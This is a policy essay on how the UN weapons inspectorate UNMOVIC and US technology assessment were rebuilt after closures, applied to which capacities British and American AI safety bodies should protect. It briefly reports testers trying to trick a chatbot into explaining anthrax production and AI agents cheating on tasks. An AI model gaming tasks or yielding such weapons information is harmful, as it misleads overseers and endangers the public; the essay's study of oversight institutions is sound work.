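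The Council approved Blix's plan in April. By the end of August he had 42 professional staff from 20 countries and had chosen people for all the senior posts, according to UNMOVIC's *Second quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). UNSCOM at its peak had about 60 staff in New York and another 130 in Iraq, two thirds of them inspectors, as Al Bawaba's *UN* (2000) reported. Within six months of Blix's arrival, UNMOVIC had at least 70 percent as many headquarters staff as UNSCOM had at its peak.

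The first training course ran from 11 July to 10 August, with 44 people from 19 countries. They studied Iraq's weapons programmes, inspection methods and the law behind the inspectors' rights. Academics from Columbia University taught the cultural part and the US government provided health and safety training, both free of charge. About half the trainees stayed on as core staff, and the others became a reserve UNMOVIC could call up later, according to the Arms Control Association's *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report*. Another 58 people began the second course, in France, that November (UNMOVIC (2000)).

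UNMOVIC's staff all worked for the United Nations, unlike UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors, and UNMOVIC could choose its own people and train them to a common standard. Ewen Buchanan, who served both commissions, recalled in his *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that he got his UNSCOM post after the commission asked the British Foreign Office to find somebody and a former colleague there suggested him. Britain paid his salary.

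While some staff recruited and trained, others worked through what UNSCOM had left. They began merging its databases into one secure system that inspectors could also use from Baghdad. They reviewed its inspection procedures and planned the visits that would establish a new baseline. In June 2001 UNMOVIC still relied on UNSCOM's material for its analysis, RFE/RL reported, but it was about to add commercial satellite images. It was also short of office space in New York, and Blix warned that continued overcrowding would harm its work.

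By the end of August 2000, about eight months after the Security Council decided to create it, UNMOVIC considered itself ready to start preparatory work in Iraq. The inspectorate was usable but thinly staffed. It still had only 23 trained inspectors on its roster in November, and it would have had few people to spare if an inspection went wrong or several had to happen at once.

### Two more years to prepare

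Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors gave UNMOVIC time to train a much stronger staff. Blix wanted a pool of about 300 inspectors, with some 130 in Iraq at a time, according to The Independent. When he opened the sixth basic course in Vienna on 7 October 2002, he noted that UNMOVIC had held the first five while Iraq was still refusing (Blix (2002), in *The UNMOVIC Mission*). After the seventh course, in early 2003, it had trained 380 people from 55 countries.

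UNMOVIC also changed how inspectors worked together. Each UNSCOM mission had its own temporary team and its own chief inspector, who reported only to the executive chairman. UNMOVIC planned for a resident team with a permanent chief inspector for each kind of weapon, and it circulated mission reports to the whole team so that others could correct mistakes. *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg, 2004) explains that it also added a mixed unit for sites that a single discipline could not handle. At an ammunition depot, for instance, inspectors may not know whether a shell contains a chemical agent, a biological agent or ordinary explosive. Units often borrowed members from each other, and the mixed teams sometimes found things nobody had expected.

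Detectors had also become smaller, faster and more accurate since 1998. UNMOVIC and the IAEA linked their databases so analysts could search for a supplier or factory across nuclear, chemical, biological and missile records. Findlay, who described these preparations for the Arms Control Association, thought UNMOVIC had used the waiting period "to great advantage". A rebuilt body can therefore be better than the old one in some respects if it has time to study what went wrong.

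### 111 days in Iraq

The Security Council passed its new resolution on 8 November 2002, and inspections began 19 days later, on 27 November. UNMOVIC had already existed for more than 35 months, so the 19 days measure how quickly a prepared organisation could deploy, not how quickly the UN could build one.

By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 people in Iraq, 84 of them inspectors, and 75 professional staff in New York (UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003)). Based on figures reported in 2000, UNSCOM had about 87 inspectors in Iraq at its peak. UNMOVIC had therefore roughly matched its predecessor's peak within three months of returning, but it was still well short of Blix's target of 130. Some inspectors were rotating out at the time of the count, so the usual number may have been higher.

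UNMOVIC kept its early inspections low-key, partly to see how Iraq would react. When Iraq offered little resistance, UNMOVIC moved to about eight inspections a day. Teams averaged eight inspectors, though some had two and the largest had 40.

Until the start of 2003, UNMOVIC's inspectors concentrated on the new baseline. At sites that UNSCOM had visited, they went through every building, including any put up since 1998, and recorded its purpose and contents. They checked equipment that UNSCOM had tagged, attached new tamper-proof tags and seals from a stock of some 35,000, took samples, chose places for cameras and asked the staff what they had been doing. Iraq also handed over a declaration of more than 12,000 pages, which contained little new about the old weapons programmes but a good deal about its missile projects and civilian biological work since 1998. Inspectors could then check this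 information on the ground.

In mid-January the inspectors turned to investigation, following up documents, earlier findings and tips from about a dozen governments. By the time they withdrew on 17 March, they had visited 411 sites, 88 of which no UN team had inspected before. The IAEA's separate nuclear team had carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites.

The new baseline was a large achievement for 16 weeks' work, but it was incomplete. UNMOVIC had not yet opened its planned office in Basra, and its teams inspected only seven sites in the southern third of the country. It had asked 28 Iraqis for private interviews, and at first all of them refused. The cameras and other equipment for long-term monitoring were still in Cyprus at the end of February, waiting for shipment to Baghdad, and UNMOVIC never installed them.

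Much of the recovered knowledge went out of date during the next gap in inspections, so returning inspectors would have had to restore the baseline again. In March 2003 UNMOVIC knew where to find more than 7,900 pieces of equipment that Iraq could use for civilian or weapons production. Four years later, Perricos told the Council that UNMOVIC had lost track of all but a few (UN Security Council's *The situation concerning Iraq* (2007)). Somebody had also broken into the bunkers that UN inspectors had seen sealed in 1994 at Muthanna, once Iraq's main chemical weapons plant.

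### Why UNMOVIC had it easier than most

Few successor agencies inherit as much as UNMOVIC did. It took over all of UNSCOM's assets and archive and some of its staff, with no gap between the two bodies, according to The Herald. Blix had run the IAEA for years, and the nuclear team he worked alongside had never closed.

Money was not an obstacle either. UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekéus, had spent much of his time asking governments for funds, but from 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8 percent of the proceeds from Iraqi oil sales under UN control. Buchanan explained that the Council later let Iraq sell more oil without reducing the percentage, so UNSCOM took in much more than it spent. UNMOVIC was also funded by Iraqi oil sales and did not have to compete for a share of the regular UN budget.

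Governments helped once inspections started. New Zealand supplied medical and communications staff, Switzerland provided workers to refurbish the Baghdad office, and the United States and France flew surveillance aircraft. But this was during a crisis that had the Security Council's full attention, and a body rebuilt in quieter times could hardly expect as much help.

UNMOVIC's inspectors also had an easier job than UNSCOM's. Rosenberg wrote that they found Iraq's declarations about its sites for 1998–2002 accurate and much of the equipment too broken even for legitimate use. They concluded that they had seen no evidence of revived weapons programmes, and the Iraq Survey Group, with 1,400 experts and far more time, did not overturn that conclusion. This is good evidence of their judgement and independence, since both Washington and London were pressing them to find more. It is weaker evidence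 that they could have uncovered a well-hidden programme, such as the one UNSCOM took four years to get Iraq to admit to.

There is no clean measurement of how much investigative skill UNMOVIC recovered. David Kelly, a celebrated UNSCOM inspector, used to visit Peter Prosser's team in Iraq. Prosser, who led UNMOVIC's biological analysis, told The Herald that he used to say his team could learn more from Kelly in an hour and a half than from Prosser himself in a week and a half. If Prosser was right, a month-long course could not have turned a good microbiologist into another Kelly, and UNMOVIC did better because it could still hire people who had worked with Kelly.

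Experience in weapons inspection could also be the wrong kind. Buchanan gave the example of an Iraqi factory that supposedly made single-cell protein, a food or animal feed grown from microbes. UNSCOM sent some of the world's best weapons inspectors, but he thought specialists in single-cell protein would have seen within five minutes that the equipment did not fit the story. UNMOVIC recruited from industry and universities as well as defence, so it could fill some gaps with knowledge that UNSCOM had never had. A successor can hire people with this kind of expertise on the open market, however long its predecessor has been closed.

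### Plans for a permanent inspectorate

UNMOVIC kept its trained people available for several years after the invasion. By early 2004, its permanent staff had shrunk by about 10 percent since inspections ended, but its roster had not shrunk (Findlay 2004, in *Preserving UNMOVIC*). According to Rosenberg, about 25 inspectors could leave at 24 hours' notice, and UNMOVIC could mobilise some 370 others within one to two weeks. These were the planners' estimates, and nobody tested them with a second large mission, but the times are much shorter than the eight months it took to assemble a minimal inspectorate in 2000.

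People on a roster have other jobs and cost the UN nothing from day to day, but the roster needs upkeep. UNMOVIC held 39 training courses between 2000 and 2007, most with help from host governments, and had 380 people on its roster at the end.

Rosenberg proposed turning this into a permanent body with 30 to 35 inspectors and technical experts, fewer than 20 support staff and a roster. It would advise the Security Council, keep records of inspection methods and train new inspectors between missions. It would work mainly on biological weapons and missiles, which had no international inspectorate. Ron Cleminson, a Canadian member of the commission that oversaw UNMOVIC, wanted a core staff of 276, more than five times as many as Rosenberg proposed.

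The smaller version would have cost little compared with military or intelligence spending. In the mid-2000s UNMOVIC had a budget of about $12 million a year and 60 staff in New York. At the same cost per head, 50 to 55 people would cost $10–11 million a year. Keeping such a unit from 2007 to 2026 would have cost roughly $200 million, ignoring inflation.

Deciding where to house it was harder. One possibility was the UN's disarmament department, which already kept a list of experts for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks. Findlay saw that this would give a small and neglected department real operational work. But the General Assembly's finance committees would control the inspectors' budget, and developing countries might cut it because they feared inspection or had more urgent needs. The department would also have had to learn to protect weapons secrets, and the Secretary-General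 might lose the trust of some governments over a disputed inspection.

Findlay preferred to keep UNMOVIC and change its mandate. Its name did not mention Iraq, its structure had worked, and it answered directly to the Security Council. He suggested funding it with an endowment from wealthy governments and private foundations, since the Iraqi oil funds would run out. A missile inspectorate would still have lacked a general rule to enforce, because the 150-kilometre limit applied only to Iraq and no treaty limited missile range for all countries.

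France and Sweden led the quiet campaign for a permanent body, and Britain joined them. The United States refused to discuss the subject until its own search in Iraq was over, and then wanted to close UNMOVIC. In 2004 Findlay expected that the permanent Council members who wanted to save UNMOVIC's capabilities, above all France and Britain, would not accept outright abolition. Cleminson (2007) warned in *International Verification of WMD Proliferation* that the legacy "should not be lost by default". Weeks later, Britain and the United States proposed the resolution that ended UNMOVIC's mandate, and France voted for it.

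Besides citing the cost, opponents reasonably argued that Iraq had admitted UNMOVIC under threat of invasion, and that few other governments would accept such intrusive inspections without a similar threat. A standing inspectorate might have spent years waiting for permission to go anywhere. Supporters answered that some governments would invite inspectors to clear their names, and that the Council could also use the experts for advice. Both uses are plausible, but neither would need close to 380 inspectors.

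### Where the inspectors' expertise went

When UNMOVIC closed, Buchanan told The Herald that its expertise had "largely been lost" and that the roster would wither. He and other former staff regretted the closure after years of work there, but their prediction about the roster follows from how it worked. With nobody running courses or updating addresses, people retire, change fields or lose touch. If a tenth of the 380 had become unavailable each year, about 200 would have been left in 2013 and about 50 in 2026.

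Some expertise moved to other organisations. Buchanan went to the UN's disarmament office. The IAEA was to get UNMOVIC's surveillance cameras, and other equipment was to go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Former UNSCOM inspectors had already taken important posts in both organisations. Others helped to improve the Secretary-General's arrangements for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks, including a separate roster, training and a network of laboratories.

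The UN used those arrangements in 2013 to investigate reports of chemical attacks in Syria. The Swedish scientist who led the mission had been a chief inspector for UNSCOM until 1998 and had run two chemical inspections and a biological one in Iraq. Most of his team came from the OPCW, a standing organisation, with medical specialists from the World Health Organization. The mission therefore drew on UNSCOM's experience mainly through its leader.

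The UN could manage without UNMOVIC's roster in Syria because the OPCW, founded in 1997, had kept chemical inspectors in regular work. For biological weapons, the Secretary-General's roster fills only part of the gap, because he can investigate alleged use but not secret production. UNMOVIC's missile specialists had no comparable organisation to join. The damage a closure does depends a great deal on whether another body does similar work and can hire the people who leave.

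The OPCW's later work in Syria also shows that some tasks are slow even for experienced inspectors. Its experts spent years trying to verify what Syria had declared about its chemical weapons. UNSCOM had done the same in Iraq, where the declarations grew from two and a half pages to about 10,000 over seven years. The inspectors in Syria had fewer powers than UNSCOM and less support from powerful governments.

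### Technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office

Congress started rebuilding technology assessment in 2002, when it directed GAO to take up the work. Unlike UNMOVIC, GAO did not inherit a staff, because OTA had been closed for six years and its analysts had dispersed. GAO could read OTA's published reports and already had a budget, offices and the authority to examine federal programmes, so it needed analysts and a method more than legislation.

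GAO's output of technology assessments grew slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it produced 16 from 2002 to 2019, or slightly less than one a year. OTA would have produced more than three a year even if only one in ten of its roughly 750 products had been a full assessment.

In 2019, 17 years after it began doing technology assessments, GAO created a separate office for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The office had 49 analysts and planned to grow to 140, close to OTA's former limit of 143 staff, but the two sizes are not fully comparable because the new office also does other work. OTA had reached full size in about five years, so GAO's much slower growth before 2019 is better evidence that Congress asked for little than that analysts are hard to find.

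Members of Congress also had a say in which studies OTA did, through its bipartisan board. GAO is an audit agency with a single head and no such board. It may be harder to close because it has many other duties and many more users in Congress. But technology assessment has to compete with auditing inside GAO, and a committee that wants an early warning about a new technology is dealing with an organisation that mostly examines how existing programmes have performed.

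### Recovery by capacity

UNMOVIC matched UNSCOM's staff numbers long before it could have matched its experience, and GAO could do OTA's work without holding OTA's place in Congress. In the table, "measured" means that a date or count supports the entry, and "judgement" means that the entry rests on testimony or inference. The table includes the Administrative Conference, which Congress defunded in 1995, because of its budget.

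| Capacity | Gap | What survived | What came back, and when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection mandate for Iraq | None | Iraq's obligations and UNSCOM's tasks | The mandate, on the day UNSCOM ended | Measured |
| Budget of the Administrative Conference | 14 years | The federal budget process | $1.5 million in 2009, by one line in a spending act | Measured |
| Headquarters staff for Iraq | Less than a year | Some UNSCOM staff and all its files | 42 professionals after 8 months; 75 after 38 months | Measured |
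| Inspectors in Iraq | Almost 4 years | Veterans whom UNMOVIC could hire | 84 within 3 months of returning, against about 87 at UNSCOM's peak | Measured |
| Investigative skill | Almost 4 years | Veterans, reports and procedures | Enough for sound conclusions by March 2003; no test against a well-hidden programme | Judgement |
| Baseline at Iraqi sites | Almost 4 years | UNSCOM's records and equipment tags | Much of it within 16 weeks, with little coverage of the south | Visits measured; completeness a judgement |
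| Long-term monitoring in Iraq | Since December 1998 | Equipment and plans | Never restored before UNMOVIC closed | Measured |
| Standing UN roster for biological and missile inspections | Since 2007 | Scattered experts; a separate roster for alleged biological attacks | Partial for biological weapons, apparently nothing for missiles | Judgement |
| Technology assessments for Congress | About 6 years | OTA's reports and GAO's own organisation | 16 assessments by 2019, probably well below OTA's rate | Count measured; comparison a judgement |
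| A board of members from both parties to guide those assessments | Since OTA closed | The 1972 act | Not restored | Measured |

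## What an AI safety body should protect first

The main AI safety bodies in Britain and the United States are still open, so they can protect their capacities before they lose any. Protection takes money and staff time that could otherwise go into testing, so they have to choose what to protect first. The best choice depends on what each body has, how quickly it loses value and how long it would take to replace.

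### What the two bodies have

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. When its directors wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's website still described it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a committee letter from September that year, places the AI minister in the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Ministers have evidently been rearranging the departments around AISI. Because AISI is part of a department and has no founding act, they could also merge or close it without a new law from Parliament.

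The American body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department, and has changed its name twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The advocacy group ARI, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that change as a continuation of the body's core mission. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's web page for the body is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A bill summarised in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would write the center into law.

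AISI has much more money than CAISI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 Budget would give it another £120 million (about $161 million). Accounts of CAISI's budget differ. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says it was allocated $10 million for fiscal year 2026, while the think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a planned increase from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors another bill to give the center a legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

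The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes a visit in May 2026 during which a reporter watched four AISI experts try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. AISI also has close ties to the intelligence services, and in June 2026 it listed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the United States, CAISI leads only unclassified tests and works with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on classified ones, so much of the government's classified know-how about AI probably sits outside it.

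Both bodies can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In May 2026 the American center agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). A minister told the House of Lords in a June debate that AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

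AISI's access to new models also depended on the White House, which in September asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director told MPs that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The White House reversed its decision after Britain's AI minister lobbied against it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*,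 put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that AISI could no longer take privileged access for granted.

Since December 2025, AISI has coordinated an international network of ten members that work on measuring and testing advanced AI. They include the United States, the European Union, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a record of a parliamentary debate. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

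The two bodies differ most in their influence on government decisions. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, cited AISI's advice before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). In September, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In Washington, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department or NIST (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). But AISI's influence depends on the interest of one prime minister, and no law would require the next one to consider its advice.

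### Why test methods age quickly

Much of what an arms inspector knows stays useful for decades, because mustard agent has the same chemistry now as it had in 1991. AI testers have to replace their tests much sooner, because a test no longer shows how much better one model is than another once the newest models can pass every task in it.

The useful life of a test depends on how fast models improve. Testers often measure this by the length of task a model can finish, counted in the time a human expert would need. If the best model can finish tasks of length *h*, the hardest task in the test has length *H*, and the length that models can manage doubles every *d* months, then the test lasts for about

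$$M = d \log_2(H/h)$$

months. Suppose the best model can finish one-hour tasks and the hardest task takes an expert 16 hours. Models need four doublings to reach it. If they double every eight months, the test lasts 32 months, and if they double every four months it lasts only 16.

Ministers gave those two rates for cyber skills in the spring of 2026, when they wrote in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* that AISI now found capabilities doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. In the example above, that acceleration would have halved the life of a new test.

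Know-how becomes outdated as well as forgotten. Suppose staff lose 4 percent of their know-how each month, as Lockheed did, and what they retain loses half its value each year because AI models have changed. Half the total value would then be gone in about seven months, rather than the 17 it would take through forgetting alone.

Skill in designing tests stays useful longer than any particular test. A good tester can tell whether a model has solved a task or found a way round it, a problem NIST covers in a blog post on cheating by AI agents. A tester also learns how companies describe their models and which awkward questions they tend to avoid. Most of this knowledge would still be useful after several generations of models.

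If AISI closed, the loss would be rapid at first and slower later. After a year, its former testers would still know far more than most recruits. After five years, a good newcomer who had worked on recent models might know more than they did about current systems, though less about running a test for a government. AISI's old tests would also be out of date, so a successor would gain little from reusing them and would need people who could write new ones.

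### Models that outsiders can no longer test

Companies usually run their most advanced models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. When a company withdraws such a model, outsiders can no longer test it. The company may keep the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but nobody else can run the model without the company's permission.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, unlike a closed one. CAISSI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. If CAISSI keeps a copy, a tester could run a new test on it in 2036. For a closed model withdrawn before then, the tester would have only the results recorded while it was available.

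A test before release can be even harder to repeat, because the company may change the model or its safeguards before customers get it, and the version that testers examined may never be on sale. If AISI can test a model only after its release, it can still measure what the model does, but it cannot warn the developer before the public starts using it.

In this respect a closed model resembles the centrifuge workshops in Iran more than a country's defence budget. But the loss is easier to prevent with a model than with centrifuges, because a company can store an old model and let testers use it later.

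AISI's cyber tests of 2025 and 2026 show why old models matter. Without comparable tests of successive models, ministers could not have said that progress had sped up.

Suppose AISI had closed in the autumn of 2025 and a successor had opened a year later. In that year, the length of task that models could finish would have multiplied by about 2.8 at the old rate and by eight at the new one. If the successor found an eightfold rise, it could calculate the average rate for the year, but without results for the models released in between, it couldn't tell whether progress had been steady or come in one jump.

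It would also have trouble finding models to link its tests to AISI's. The newest models might get nearly every task right on the old test, so their results would show little about how scores on the two tests relate. Older models would make a better link, but companies might have withdrawn them. A testing body therefore needs to run each new test on older models while they are still available, before it retires the old test.

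### Four protections and a store of old models

Most of the protections are cheap by AISI's standards. As an illustration, suppose that a year of a specialist's time costs £100,000, including overheads.

A paid roster would keep former testers available. Like UNMOVIC's roster, it would need regular upkeep, and AI testers would need to practise more often than weapons inspectors because AI testing methods go out of date faster. Sixty people on a retainer of £10,000 a year, with another £5,000 each for an annual exercise, would cost £900,000 a year. Three staff to organise the exercises and renew security clearances would bring the total to £1.2 million.

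The main difficulty would be conflicts of interest. Many AISI staff came from AI companies, and some will probably go back. Someone employed by OpenAI can hardly test an unreleased model from Anthropic, or judge one from OpenAI. The roster would have to rely on people in universities, nonprofits and other parts of government. CAISI already does something similar, finding experts through guest research posts and nonprofits as well as ordinary hiring, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Someone would also need to maintain these arrangements if the center closed.

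A second institution could hold copies of the records and test sets. Four people might manage this for £400,000 a year. They would need to keep the scores and full output of each test, the exact version of the model and the settings. Inspect is already safe from being lost this way, because the software is public and other institutes use it. The biological and cyber tests are harder to copy, since some contain dangerous information and some results are company secrets. Every copy also adds a risk that test questions will leak into a model's training data, in which case a high score would mean little.

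Whoever holds a copy of a safety body's data should be outside that body's chain of command. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* (2026) about reports that officials had told the American center to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Four days later, his office released *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). By November, NIST's website listed at least the assessment of GLM-5.2. A copy held by another office under the same officials would have protected the data but not the public's access to it. In Britain, the biological tests could go to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. However, the lab would answer to the same government as AISI.

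Joint testing would spread skills that written records can't teach. If British and Canadian testers run the same tests on the same model, each institute learns how the other works, and either could continue the series alone. Ten staff, with computing and travel, might cost £1.6 million a year. Burnham's offer to open AISI's expertise to other countries could do the same if it leads to shared work as well as advice. But partners need permission to use the models. The September request came from another network member's government, so the United States could also block joint tests of American models.

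AISI could also keep its cyber series unbroken by paying a partner or a university to run the same tests on each important model. With ten people and £1 million of computing, this would cost £2 million a year. AISI would repeat a few of the tests itself to check that the results agreed.

A statutory right to be consulted would cost little money, but Parliament would have to spend time on it and ministers would have to give up some freedom. An act could require ministers to ask for AISI's advice before certain decisions and to publish a reply. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A duty to reply in public would at least show when ministers had stopped consulting AISI. At the State Department,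 such a change was hard to see when the under secretary's rights lapsed.

A power to demand access to models would need legislation too, and it might not cover the models that matter most. A law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, for example, would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

Companies could also agree to store withdrawn models for later tests. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so storage is cheap. Securing the files and maintaining software to run them would cost more. A company might also worry about theft, or about a later test finding faults in an old product.

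The roster, the copies, the joint tests and the cyber series would together cost £5.2 million a year, or about $7 million. Over five years that is £26 million, roughly a fifth of the extra money AISI received in the October Budget. For CAISI, the same measures would take 70 percent of a $10 million budget, so it would have to choose among them much more strictly.

### A rule for setting priorities

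One way to compare the options is to estimate the loss that each protection would prevent for every pound spent:

$$S = \frac{V \times Y \times p}{C}$$

*V* is the capacity's value per year, *Y* is the number of years a country would be without it, *p* is the chance of losing it and *C* is the cost of protecting it. *Y* includes both the waiting time and the rebuilding time.

The numbers in the table are illustrative and assume that a government would wait four years before deciding to rebuild. It would then restore the budget at once, access to models in one year, foreign partnerships in two, a team of testers in three and a working place in policy debates in four. The estimate for testers is consistent with AISI's history, since it grew from nothing to more than 100 technical staff in less than three years. Lost records and missed tests can never be recovered, so their *Y* is ten years,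 the whole period considered.

| Capacity | Value per year, out of 10 | Years without it | Chance of loss within five years | Cost of five years' protection, £ million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and test sets | 3 | 10 | 20% | 2 | 3.0 |
| Experienced testers | 8 | 7 | 30% | 6 | 2.8 |
| Access to unreleased models | 10 | 5 | 40% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Right to be consulted | 5 | 8 | 40% | 10 | 1.6 |
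| Unbroken cyber series | 5 | 10 | 30% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Partner institutes | 4 | 6 | 20% | 8 | 0.6 |
| Budget | 10 | 4 | 20% | 20 | 0.4 |

The costs given for access and for the right to be consulted stand in for political effort. The £20 million for the budget would be a reserve to keep a small core team employed if funding stopped.

Records rank first because they are easy to copy, but their rank depends on how fast they lose value. If their value halved every year, ten years without them would mean a loss of 4.3 points instead of 30, and their score would drop from 3.0 to about 0.4, moving them from first place to sixth. Test questions probably lose value about that fast, whereas the results of old tests stay useful as long as anyone wants to compare new models with old ones. AISI should therefore copy the results before the questions.

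The testers' rank depends on how much the roster costs. If the retainer doubled to £20,000 a year, the roster would cost £9 million over five years instead of £6 million. The testers' score would fall from 2.8 to about 1.9, and they would drop from second to third, just behind access.

The right to be consulted probably scores too high in the table, because the formula assumes that a protection always works. The rights that ACDA's negotiators won in the merger worked for less than two years. If a statute prevented only a quarter of the loss, the score would be 0.4, tied with the budget for the lowest in the table.

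A shorter waiting time also changes the order. If the government decided to rebuild immediately, testers would score 1.2 and access 0.4. The cyber series would stay at 1.5, because the tests missed during even a short closure would still be missing, and it would move up from fifth to second.

The budget scores low partly because each capacity is scored separately. If a core team funded by the reserve shortened the absence of both testers and access by two years, the budget's score would rise from 0.4 to about 0.8. Testers also have little to do without access to a model, and access is no use to an institute without testers, so a body that protected only one of them would waste much of the money.

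### How much time is left

The order also depends on when governments will most need the advice. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the AI Security Institute (2026) told Burnham in a letter of 29 November 2026 that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The institute thought capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them, but stressed that this was highly uncertain.

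Suppose the most important decisions about advanced AI are three years away. If a government closed AISI now and waited four years to rebuild it, ministers would have none of its capacities when they needed them, not even the budget, which a vote could restore in a day. Even if the government reversed the closure at once, a new team of testers might only just be ready. Any capacity that takes more than three years to rebuild would return too late for those decisions.

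The next table uses the same illustrative numbers but counts only the years before the decisions. For records and the cyber series, which never return, it counts all of those years.

| Capacity | Score with 3 years left | Score with 10 years left | Score with 30 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced testers | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Access to unreleased models | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Records and test sets | 0.9 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
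| Right to be consulted | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Unbroken cyber series | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Partner institutes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Budget | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If three years are left, an AI safety body should give testers and access equal first priority. Differences in rebuilding time no longer matter, because nothing lost could be rebuilt within that period. The body should instead protect capacities that are immediately useful and likely to disappear. The roster would also have to be ready to work within weeks, so its members would need current clearances and recent practice, and another public body would need the authority to call them up.

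With thirty years left, records and the cyber series lead. The score for records is too high if they include many old test questions, but results from the 2020s could still help people see how AI had developed, much as old climate measurements do for the weather. The main danger over such a long period is that several governments will each have a chance to close the body. If the chance of closure is 20 percent in every five years, the chance of at least one closure in thirty years is

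$$1 - 0.8^6 \approx 0.74$$

or about three in four. A long-term plan should therefore assume that the body will close at some point and that other people will have to carry on its work.

A roster of 60 of today's testers would shrink to two or three people in thirty years if a tenth of those remaining became unavailable each year. The body would need a steady supply of younger people who had worked with the older ones, perhaps through university posts or exchanges with partner institutes. It would also have to move the records to new equipment every few years and keep notes on what each test measured, since the original authors might all be gone.

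Nobody knows which of these periods is right, so capacities that score well in all of them deserve protection first. Experienced testers score well in all of them, and their skills are harder to preserve in a contract or an archive than the other leading capacities. Copies of test results also score well and cost very little. CAISSI could pay for a roster of testers and a second set of records with about $2.1 million a year, roughly a fifth of a $10 million budget. Access to models matters as much as testers when time is short, but neither body can secure it with its own money.

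### Skills outside government

A sceptic could reply that much of this expertise would survive without a public body. AI companies test their own models, universities study them, and private firms and nonprofits sell or publish evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a British AI assurance industry that includes Apollo Research and Faculty AI, employs about 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They also say that AISI faces growing competition from American nonprofits. If AISI closed, its testers could move to these organisations and keep doing the same work, an option few of ACDA's treaty lawyers had outside government.

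This is a good reason to expect a faster recovery than in arms control. If a new institute could hire enough experienced people from the private sector to rebuild its team in one year instead of three, the score for testers with ten years left would fall from 2.8 to 2.0, still tied with access for second place. But AISI already pays less than private employers, and recruits might be less willing to accept lower pay from a government that had closed the previous institute.

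Outside testers can't replace the other capacities as easily. A company testing its own model has a commercial interest in the result, and an independent firm may depend on that company for access or income. A private evaluator can get a security clearance, but it has no standing duty to advise ministers and may not be allowed to combine its findings with secret intelligence. When AISI lost access in September, a British minister could raise the matter with Washington, whereas a private evaluator would have had more trouble getting the White House to change its mind.

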